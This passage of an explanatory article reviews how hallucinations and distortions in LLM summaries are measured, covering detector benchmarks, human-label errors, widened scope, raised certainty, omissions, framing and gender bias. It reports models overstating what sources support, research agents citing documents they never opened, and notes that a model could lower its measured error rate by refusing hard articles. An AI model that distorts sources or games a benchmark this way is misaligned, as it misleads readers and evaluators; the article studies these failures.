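The detectors did badly. The best was RAGAS, a claim-splitting method that used GPT-4o, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 reached 55.3%. GPT-4o reached 56.2% when judging whole summaries with a simple prompt, and 52.2% when asked to reason step by step. Most mistakes were missed errors. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of wrong verdicts came from passing unwanted hallucinations as consistent. The MiniCheck detectors missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

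FaithBench is made of cases that confuse detectors, so it makes them look weak. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also tested detectors on three other collections: AggreFact, with summaries by older systems; RAGTruth, with summaries by early chatbots such as GPT-3.5; and TofuEval, with summaries of meetings. They left benign and questionable cases out of FaithBench. The figures are balanced accuracies.

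| Detector | What it checks | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Single claims | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Single claims | 74.3% | 73.3% | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
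| HHEM-2.1-Open | Single claims | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% |

Bao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher when it judged a summary's claims separately than when it judged the summary whole. In the wider comparison, this held only for the hard cases in FaithBench, and GPT-4o did better with whole summaries on the other three collections. Even on FaithBench, GPT-4o scored 65.9% on whole summaries with a different prompt, which erased the advantage. No detector averaged more than 78% across the four collections. Neither team tested a question-answering method, although Lamsiyah and colleagues consider such methods the most effective.

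### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge, using a language model. Before it assesses a summary, they give it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and explained the hallucinations. In the test on FaithBench, they gave it the nine other annotated summaries for each article.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. It detected 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones, a specificity of 87%. With more examples, it detected more errors but raised slightly more false alarms. It was unreliable on borderline summaries, flagging 34 of 84 benign ones and 38 of 67 questionable ones.

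FaithJudge works only for articles that people have already annotated. That suits a benchmark, where every new model summarizes the same articles, but FaithJudge can't check summaries of newly published articles.

The FaithJudge leaderboard combines two sets of summaries with answers to questions and short texts written from business data. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Model | Error rate, FaithBench articles | Error rate, RAGTruth articles | Overall, all four tasks |
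|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| o3-mini | 34.7% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% |

GPT-4o's error rate was four times as high on the FaithBench articles as on the RAGTruth ones, with the same judge and task. A later list, in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), gives overall error rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for the regular version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for Grok 3.

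The choice of judge matters almost as much as the choice of articles. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama 4 Maverick found hallucinations in 71 (14%), o3-mini in 52 (10%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash itself in 31 (6%). Gemini also found fewer faulty responses by o3-mini (29) than o3-mini itself did (64), so its low count for its own responses does not seem to be due to favoritism. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, which suggests that a single judge is better at comparing models than at measuring how often they err.

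### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has run a separate public leaderboard since 2023, with HHEM as the only judge. By 2025 it covered more than 130 models, and the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Late that year Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 test articles, which had a median length of about 217 words, with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and include law, medicine, finance and technical manuals. Vectara considers about half of them complex.

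Each model must summarize an article in at most a fifth of its length, without drawing inferences or using outside knowledge. HHEM scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which was then new and much more capable in general, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Several of the models with higher rates reason at length before they answer, but Vectara did not explain their results. Models that draw more conclusions from a text may break the rule against inference more often.

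The new rates were much higher than the old ones. Vectara retested many of the same models, so the rise doesn't mean that summarizers got worse. The company attributes the rise to the articles, and its breakdown supports this, since rates were consistently higher for complex articles and generally rose with length. But the instructions were also new, and the leaderboard now uses the commercial version of HHEM, while Tamber and colleagues describe the earlier one as using the free, open version. Either change could have affected the rates.

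Vectara benefits commercially from high error rates because it sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the leaderboard ends by recommending both. Vectara keeps the test articles secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. To the company's credit, its own researchers published the evidence that HHEM did little better than guessing on FaithBench.

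### How the arithmetic changes the figures

Some studies report the share of claims that are wrong, while others report the share of summaries that contain an error. The two figures can differ greatly for the same output. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, an eight-claim summary has a 0.95⁸ chance (about 66%) of being free of errors, so about 34% of such summaries contain at least one.

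Real errors are not independent. In Google's AI Overviews, 11% of claims were found to be unsupported. If errors were independent and each overview had 13 claims, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual figure was 58%. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but errors probably also cluster in certain overviews, such as those on fast-changing subjects.

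Mistakes by the detector distort the figures further. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, a true rate of 5%, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 40 of the 50 faulty summaries and also 95 of the 950 sound ones. The reported rate is 13.5%, and fewer than a third of the flagged summaries contain an error. In general, if *p* is the true rate,

reported rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

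The same detector would measure a true error rate of 30% as 31%, but a true rate of 2% as 11.4%. False alarms therefore matter more as models improve, and they make a very good model look much like a fairly good one. FaithJudge's specificity on FaithBench was 87%, so even a model that made no errors could have a measured rate of about 13% on similar articles.

The benchmarks also treat refusals differently. When a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's error rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarized. FaithJudge counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarize the article in any meaningful way. Neither benchmark measures the quality of the summaries, and Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucination altogether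 by copying out the article.

### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures depend on the human verdict being correct, but people often disagree about whether a summary is faithful. Bao and colleagues measured agreement among FaithBench's annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category.

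Human annotators may also be too lenient. Benchmarks generally define a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support, but many ask annotators for a single verdict on the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators approve a summary when most of it is right.

In one study, five small or medium-sized language models judged each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks as faithful (1) or not (0). Each summary's score was then either the minimum or the mean of its sentence scores. A three-sentence summary with one error gets 0 under the minimum, which follows the strict rule, and 0.67 under the mean, which gives partial credit. If annotators apply the strict rule, their verdicts should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

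For all five judges, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum on two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and a part of AggreFact that covers collections other than CNN and Daily Mail news. On the other two benchmarks, this was true for three of the judges. For the most accurate judge, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. The researchers calculated how many mistakes it would take to explain the result. They then had an annotator label 492 sentences by hand, and all five judges made fewer mistakes than the calculated number.

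More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had approved but in which every judge flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the approved summaries in the AggreFact part, 14% in HaluEval, and 7% and 2% in the other two benchmarks. An annotator re-read 78 of the flagged sentences and found 61 unfaithful. The sample is small, and some of the errors, especially in HaluEval, were stray website text rather than false statements. Still, a detector that agrees closely with the human labels may just be as lenient as the people who wrote them.

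In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked who was right when models and annotators disagreed. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older benchmarks, SummEval (1,600 summaries) and QAGS-C (235 summaries). The original label and the two models did not all agree in 242 SummEval cases and 41 QAGS-C cases. Two of the researchers re-judged the first 100 of these SummEval cases and all 41 from QAGS-C.

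When both models gave a different answer from the original label, the adjudicators judged the models correct in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. On SummEval, the researchers estimated increases of 3.8 and 2.3 points by assuming that the 142 unchecked cases would have followed the same pattern.

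These gains are probably overstated. The adjudicators saw the models' explanations before they decided, and an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the two adjudicators could not agree, the case was settled by a majority vote that included both models. The models' average accuracy also could not fall. When the models disagreed with each other, exactly one of them was right whatever the new label was, so their average stayed the same. When both disagreed with the original label, they had already been counted as wrong, so a new label could only help them.

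The direction of the changes is still informative because it matches what Zhang and colleagues found. After the review, the share of summaries labeled as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C. The original annotators had missed more errors than they had wrongly flagged. Judging smaller units seems to help. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that annotators agree more often when they judge a long summary clause by clause, and that checking only part of the text reduces their workload.

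## Accurate statements that change the meaning

Software that checks for unsupported statements can miss distorted meaning. The table below shows four forms of distortion in summaries of this invented research abstract: "In an eight-week trial, 90 adults over 65 with mild insomnia took either a new sleeping pill or a placebo. Those who took the pill fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average, which suggests that it may help this age group. Nine of the 45 people on the pill felt dizzy, compared with one of the 45 on the placebo."

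| Distortion | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Widened scope | The new pill may help people with insomnia fall asleep sooner. | Older adults with mild insomnia became people with insomnia. |
| Raised certainty | The new pill helps adults over 65 with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner. | "May help" became "helps". |
| Omission of a decisive point | Adults over 65 with mild insomnia fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on average with a new pill than with a placebo. | The dizziness is missing. |
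| Altered tone | With a new pill, older adults with mild insomnia fell asleep a mere 12 minutes sooner on average, and a fifth of them felt dizzy. | "Mere" adds a judgment. |

A strict entailment check should reject the summaries that widen the scope or raise the certainty, because a person could accept the abstract and still doubt them. In practice such sentences often pass. "People with insomnia" can mean some of them or nearly all, and a checker that applies the first reading will find support in the source. The summary that omits the dizziness contains only supported statements, so it would pass even a strict check.

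### Widened scope

The main evidence on widened scope comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, all of which are now old. Four were in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2. They tested six newer ones in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

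The older models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The newer models summarized only the medical half. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarized 100 full-length clinical articles.

The researchers called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of three features. The first was a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "many", as in "Older adults benefit from the pill." The second was the present tense, which makes one study's result sound like a general fact, as in "fall asleep sooner" instead of "fell asleep sooner". The third was a recommendation, such as "Doctors should consider the pill." Two experts coded the texts, and a third person, who didn't know where each text came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

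Across all 4,300 summaries of abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high as in the abstracts. Among the medical abstracts, 20% contained such a conclusion. The next table shows the share of their summaries that contained one after a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
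|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

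These changes varied in seriousness. In a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", which would mislead almost no one. Llama 3.3 made a more serious change when summarizing a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial had found that two weekly doses controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, but the summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Both changes were coded as overgeneralizations.

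Newer models tended to generalize more than older ones from the same company, although ChatGPT-4.5 did so less than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers and that training on their ratings teaches models to write that way. They did not test this explanation. The Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts. None differed from the abstracts by a statistically significant amount, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 40% was double the abstracts' 20%.

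Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain request. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but this is speculation. The instruction also didn't mention scope, and a model may not treat a broad conclusion as an inaccuracy. That could explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it increased generalization.

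The 100 clinical articles also had human summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize research for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds that a machine summary contained one were 4.85 times the odds for a human summary. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, the ratio would imply about 55% of the machine ones, which is less than three times as many.

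Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. The comparison with humans included no Llama models, so the news story itself overgeneralized the result.

A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), suggests that generics matter because people interpret them differently. In it, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated 18 research conclusions. Each participant saw some conclusions as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and others in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople thought the generics applied more broadly and were more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5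 and DeepSeek gave them even higher ratings. A scientist may therefore write a generic with exceptions in mind that a reader may miss.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2025 test on newer models. Grawitch's blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science* describes trying the test's three prompts on the study's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalizations did not reliably appear, but one article is too few to show that the problem is gone.

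The closest large test of recent systems covers research reports that draw on many documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined seven systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Their software picked out each report's main conclusions and searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them. An LLM judge then scored each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). One report stated that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but according to the cited documents, the technique only reduces it.

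The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On one of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These figures are probably too high, because a human annotator also gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that way. But even a much lower rate would mean that current systems still overstate what their sources support.

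### Raised certainty

A paraphrase can make a claim more certain without changing its scope. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist named a lung disease as one possible reason for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B, asked only to paraphrase the sentence, stated that the disease was the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient too soon.

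The researchers define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express a different degree of certainty from the source:

CD = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*δᵢ* ≠ 0]

Here *n* is the number of rewrites, and *δᵢ* is the certainty of rewrite *i* minus the certainty of its source. The bracket equals 1 if the certainty changed and 0 otherwise. The researchers also counted increases and decreases separately.

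They estimated *δ* with an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini. They gave it the two texts without identifying the original, and it used a five-point scale to rate which one stated the finding with more certainty. They then repeated the comparison with the texts in reverse order and counted the pair as a tie if the judge picked a different text each time.

To test the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the same pairs. They often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), but the judge's answers still correlated better with the group's average than a typical person's did (0.47 versus 0.34). Because certainty is so hard to judge, some of the changes the judge counted may not be real. Random mistakes should go in both directions about equally, so an imbalance between increases and decreases is stronger evidence than the total number of changes.

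Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | X-ray report, paraphrased | X-ray report, simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
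| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano did both about equally with scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray reports more often than it raised it. In news rewrites, Claude and Gemini often used journalistic phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which drop the original hedges. But the models also changed certainty in plain paraphrases, which news style can't explain. When the judge compared the same scientific findings with human journalists' stories about them, it found a change in only 23.9% of cases. This comparison is rough because the journalists were not following the same instructions as the models.

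The problem also occurred in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of the news rewrites, fewer than the smaller Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, but lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so the tendency to exaggerate is common but not universal.

People often pass on text that someone has already rewritten, so Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output up to five times. For scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came in the first round, but for X-ray reports the increases accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lower certainty hardly changed. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models had more to remove in each round.

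One proposed remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9% to 20% at temperature 0 compared with their usual settings, mostly through increases in certainty. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so both results may be right, but users can't rely on a low temperature to preserve meaning.

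Instructions helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original certainty. Together these instructions reduced the share of outputs that overstated or understated the source's certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal.

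The team also tested the models on 500 whole abstracts, using tasks that included summarization. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the software could match between the abstract and the model's output, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers treat these figures as preliminary because they had not yet checked the matching method against human judgments.

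Models can also overstate evidence when they answer questions. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes asking GPT-5 whether surgery to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomized trials, but it still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

### Omission of a decisive point

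Most of what a summary leaves out does no harm. The risk comes from leaving out small details that limit or reverse the main point, such as the "anti-" that was lost when an iPhone summary called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer". Papers and reviews often put such details near the end, as the invented abstract does with the dizziness.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries favor the beginning of a text. Four models that are now old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 mini) summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN.

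The researchers divided each source into thirds and used software to score how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. They counted a summary as favoring the beginning if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. By this measure, 5.4% to 7.6% of the review summaries and 4.0% to 6.1% of the interview summaries favored the beginning. The effect is fairly small, and some of it may be good judgment, since people often state their main point first. The score also doesn't measure whether a summary lost anything important.

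Processing the source more evenly did not fix this. When Llama 3 8B summarized each third of a review separately and joined the results, the summaries became more similar to the source as a whole, but the share that favored the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

A system may also miss a decisive point because it never read the relevant page. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna worked mainly from search-result snippets of about 585 characters and opened only 19% of the documents it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

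### Tone and framing

A summary can keep the main facts and still sound more favorable or more critical than its source. Alessa and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o mini label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted the framing as changed if the two labels differed. For product reviews, the framing changed in 14.5% of summaries by Llama 3 8B, 14.9% by Llama 3.2 3B, 16.0% by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.5% by Phi-3 mini. For interviews, the rates ranged from 21.9% to 26.2%.

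Few summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. In review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so a shopper would see less enthusiasm than the customers had expressed. In interview summaries, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

Sentiment labels are a crude measure of framing, as one of the study's examples shows. A customer praised a Samsung tablet as fun, light and often very fast, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the praise for customization and apps but dropped most of the other praise, and the label went from neutral to negative. Yet the customer was returning the tablet, so a negative summary may be fair. The measure would also count the labeling model's mistakes as changes in framing.

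The remedies had little effect. Making Llama 3 8B less likely to choose negative words reduced framing changes in reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, while the share of summaries that favored the beginning rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

A summary can also change a text's tone by changing how it expresses doubt. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One of the researchers had labeled 10 of them as real and 64 as fake, meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers. Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024, summarized the transcripts.

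The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that". Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were not simply more certain. Medical and institutional terms took up a larger share of the text. A speaker who had been rambling and guessing could therefore come across as an expert with some reservations.

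This seems to have affected a second model that classified the videos as real or fake. It mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. It also recognized more of the real videos with summaries, 8 out of 10 instead of 4, so the summaries made it more likely to classify both kinds of video as real. The study did not test whether human viewers would react the same way, and a newer summarizer might preserve more of the speaker's style.

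Framing can also favor one side of a political dispute, a problem with its own methods of measurement.

### When leaving things out is fair

Every summary has to simplify, and Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee count too much simplification as error. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and discussion sections routinely go further. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means. If every departure from the abstract's wording counts as an overgeneralization, the results include reasonable inferences as well as exaggerations, with no way to tell them apart.

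This is a good objection to counting changes like the one from "was associated" to "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's own conclusions.

But the need to simplify doesn't explain all the results. The *Journal Watch* writers condensed whole articles without significantly widening their conclusions. When Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a single scientific sentence, which requires no shortening, the certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases.

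A better test is whether the change would lead a reader to a different main conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues had their judge apply a version of this test by checking whether a claim leaves out or understates something in a way that alters its central point. A summary of the sleeping-pill trial could pass without giving the number of participants. It would fail if it didn't mention the dizziness, because that side effect might lead someone over 65 to refuse the pill. It would also fail if it left out the age group, since a 30-year-old could then assume the result applied to them.

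The answer depends on what the reader needs. A researcher choosing which papers to read in full may need only the trial's topic, while a patient needs the side effects. People also apply the test somewhat differently. Two annotators who scored 73 conclusions for Singha Roy and colleagues gave the same score in 58% of cases and were within one point of each other in 96%. The test therefore works better for clear distortions than for borderline ones.

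It also can't detect a distortion that is already in the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that language models tend to keep the favorable spin on results when they simplify medical abstracts. The simplified version could then be a fair summary of a misleading abstract.

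## Stereotypes and unequal descriptions of people

A summary can be unfair to someone without any visible sign. For example, "Mrs. Hughes manages well at home despite her arthritis" may be a reasonable summary of her care assessment, but it is a problem if the same software, given the same record about a man, would have written that he can't climb the stairs. Researchers look for this kind of bias by comparing summaries with each other.

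### Counterfactual substitution

The usual method is counterfactual substitution, which changes one attribute of a person in the source and compares the summaries of the two versions. For gender, it works like this:

1. Take a source: "Mrs. Hughes, 81, has arthritis and can't climb her stairs. Her neighbor brings her meals."
2. Make a copy that differs only in gender: "Mr. Hughes, 81, has arthritis and can't climb his stairs. His neighbor brings him meals."
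3. Have the system summarize both versions with the same instructions and settings.
4. Repeat this with many sources.
5. Compare the two sets of summaries, ignoring words such as "she" and "Mr." that have to differ.

In simplified form, a system is fair by this test if

*P*(*s* | *X*, *a*) = *P*(*s* | *X*, *a′*) for every possible summary *s*

Here *a* and *a′* are the two values of the attribute, such as female and male, and *X* is everything else in the source. The equation means that the attribute does not affect what the system is likely to write.

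Step 4 is necessary because language models choose words partly at random. Two summaries of the same text often differ, so one unequal pair is weak evidence of bias.

The method also works only on sources that still make sense after the change. A record of a mastectomy or of domestic violence would describe a different situation if the patient's gender changed, so researchers leave such records out. The method therefore can't test some of the cases in which gender matters most.

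### Three measures of bias in news summaries

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, applied this method to 683 news articles in which annotators had marked which names and pronouns referred to the same person. They changed first names, pronouns and titles but kept last names, producing two sets of 13,660 texts, each with 20 versions of every article. In one set, half the people in each article were men and half were women, while in the other, everyone in an article had the same gender. Seven models that are now old summarized the texts: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarization, and three sizes of the chatbot model Llama 2.

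Inclusion bias concerns who appears in the summary. If *p*ₘ is the share of the men in the articles whom the summaries mention, and *p*_w is the same share for women, the score is

[*p*ₘ / (1 − *p*ₘ)] ÷ [*p*_w / (1 − *p*_w)] − 1

with the larger odds always on top. If summaries mention 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the score is 0.5. Equal treatment gives 0.

Hallucination bias measures gender imbalance among people who appear in the summary but not in the source. The score is the absolute difference between the proportion of these people who are men and one half, so it ranges from 0, when half are men, to 0.5, when all or none are.

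Representation bias is bias in how a summary describes people. The researchers replaced names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral markers. They then used software to classify each summary as coming from a male or a female version of the article, based on which group of summaries it resembled more. The score is twice the share of correct classifications, minus 1, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

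| Measure | Scores of the seven models | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion bias | 0.00 to 0.04 | Men and women were almost equally likely to appear. |
| Hallucination bias | 0.31 to 0.44 | 81% to 94% of the invented people with an identifiable gender were men. |
| Representation bias | 0.04 to 0.24 | The software guessed the gender correctly 52% to 62% of the time. |

The summaries showed almost no gender bias in whom they mentioned. To check that the measure could detect such bias, the researchers asked one of the Llama 2 models to focus on the women in the text. Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

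A difference in wording isn't necessarily harmful, so the researchers read the summaries that differed most. The version of BART trained on XSum sometimes mentioned women's gender when they took powerful jobs. It wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. It described one executive, Melissa Levin, as the first woman in her role, which the article did not support. These cases were rare among thousands of summaries, and the other models showed no similar pattern.

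Steen and Markert also swapped names common among Black Americans with names common among White Americans. Only the XSum version of BART showed a clear inclusion bias (0.17), which favored people with Black-associated names.

These results may not apply to other kinds of text. News articles usually put the main people and events first, so a summarizer can do well by following the article's order, which leaves little room for bias in what it selects. Steen and Markert warn that a harder task, such as combining several documents, could produce more bias.

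### How biased sources mislead the measurements

Counting mentions of men and women in summaries of ordinary articles can give a misleading measure of a summarizer's bias, because the articles themselves mention men and women unequally. Steen and Markert found that 62% of the gendered words in the CNN and Daily Mail collection were male, as were 74% of those in XSum. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family.

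To show the effect, the researchers built four simple summarizers that copied sentences from the CNN and Daily Mail articles. They gave each one two scores. One compared the shares of male and female words in its summaries with an even split, and the other compared them with the shares in the articles.

| Summarizer | Distance from an even split | Distance from the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies three random sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 |
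| Copies the first three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Copies more sentences from sport than from family articles | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Picks sentences with male words in sport articles and with female words in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last summarizer is designed to be sexist, yet it appears the fairest when the standard is an even split between men and women. It adds so many women to the family stories that the overall numbers almost balance. Comparing the summaries with the articles shows no bias in the two neutral summarizers, but the one that selects more sport still scores worse than the sexist one, even though it does not use gender. Counterfactual substitution avoids this problem because it places men and women in the same stories.

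Choosing a standard also involves a value judgment. Requiring an even split between men and women would make a summarizer correct the imbalance in the news. Steen and Markert instead ask it to reflect the source without making the imbalance worse, since a summary that added women to a story about a men's football match would misreport it.

Substituting names creates another difficulty, because many of the "invented" men were real public figures of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush. The models sometimes restored a name the researchers had changed, or supplied a first name that the article lacked. The male majority among these names partly reflects who held power when the articles appeared. Changing the last names as well made little difference to the scores. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to well-known commentators, mostly men, who had nothing to do with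 them, which the politics of the period does not explain.

### When a name suggests a nationality

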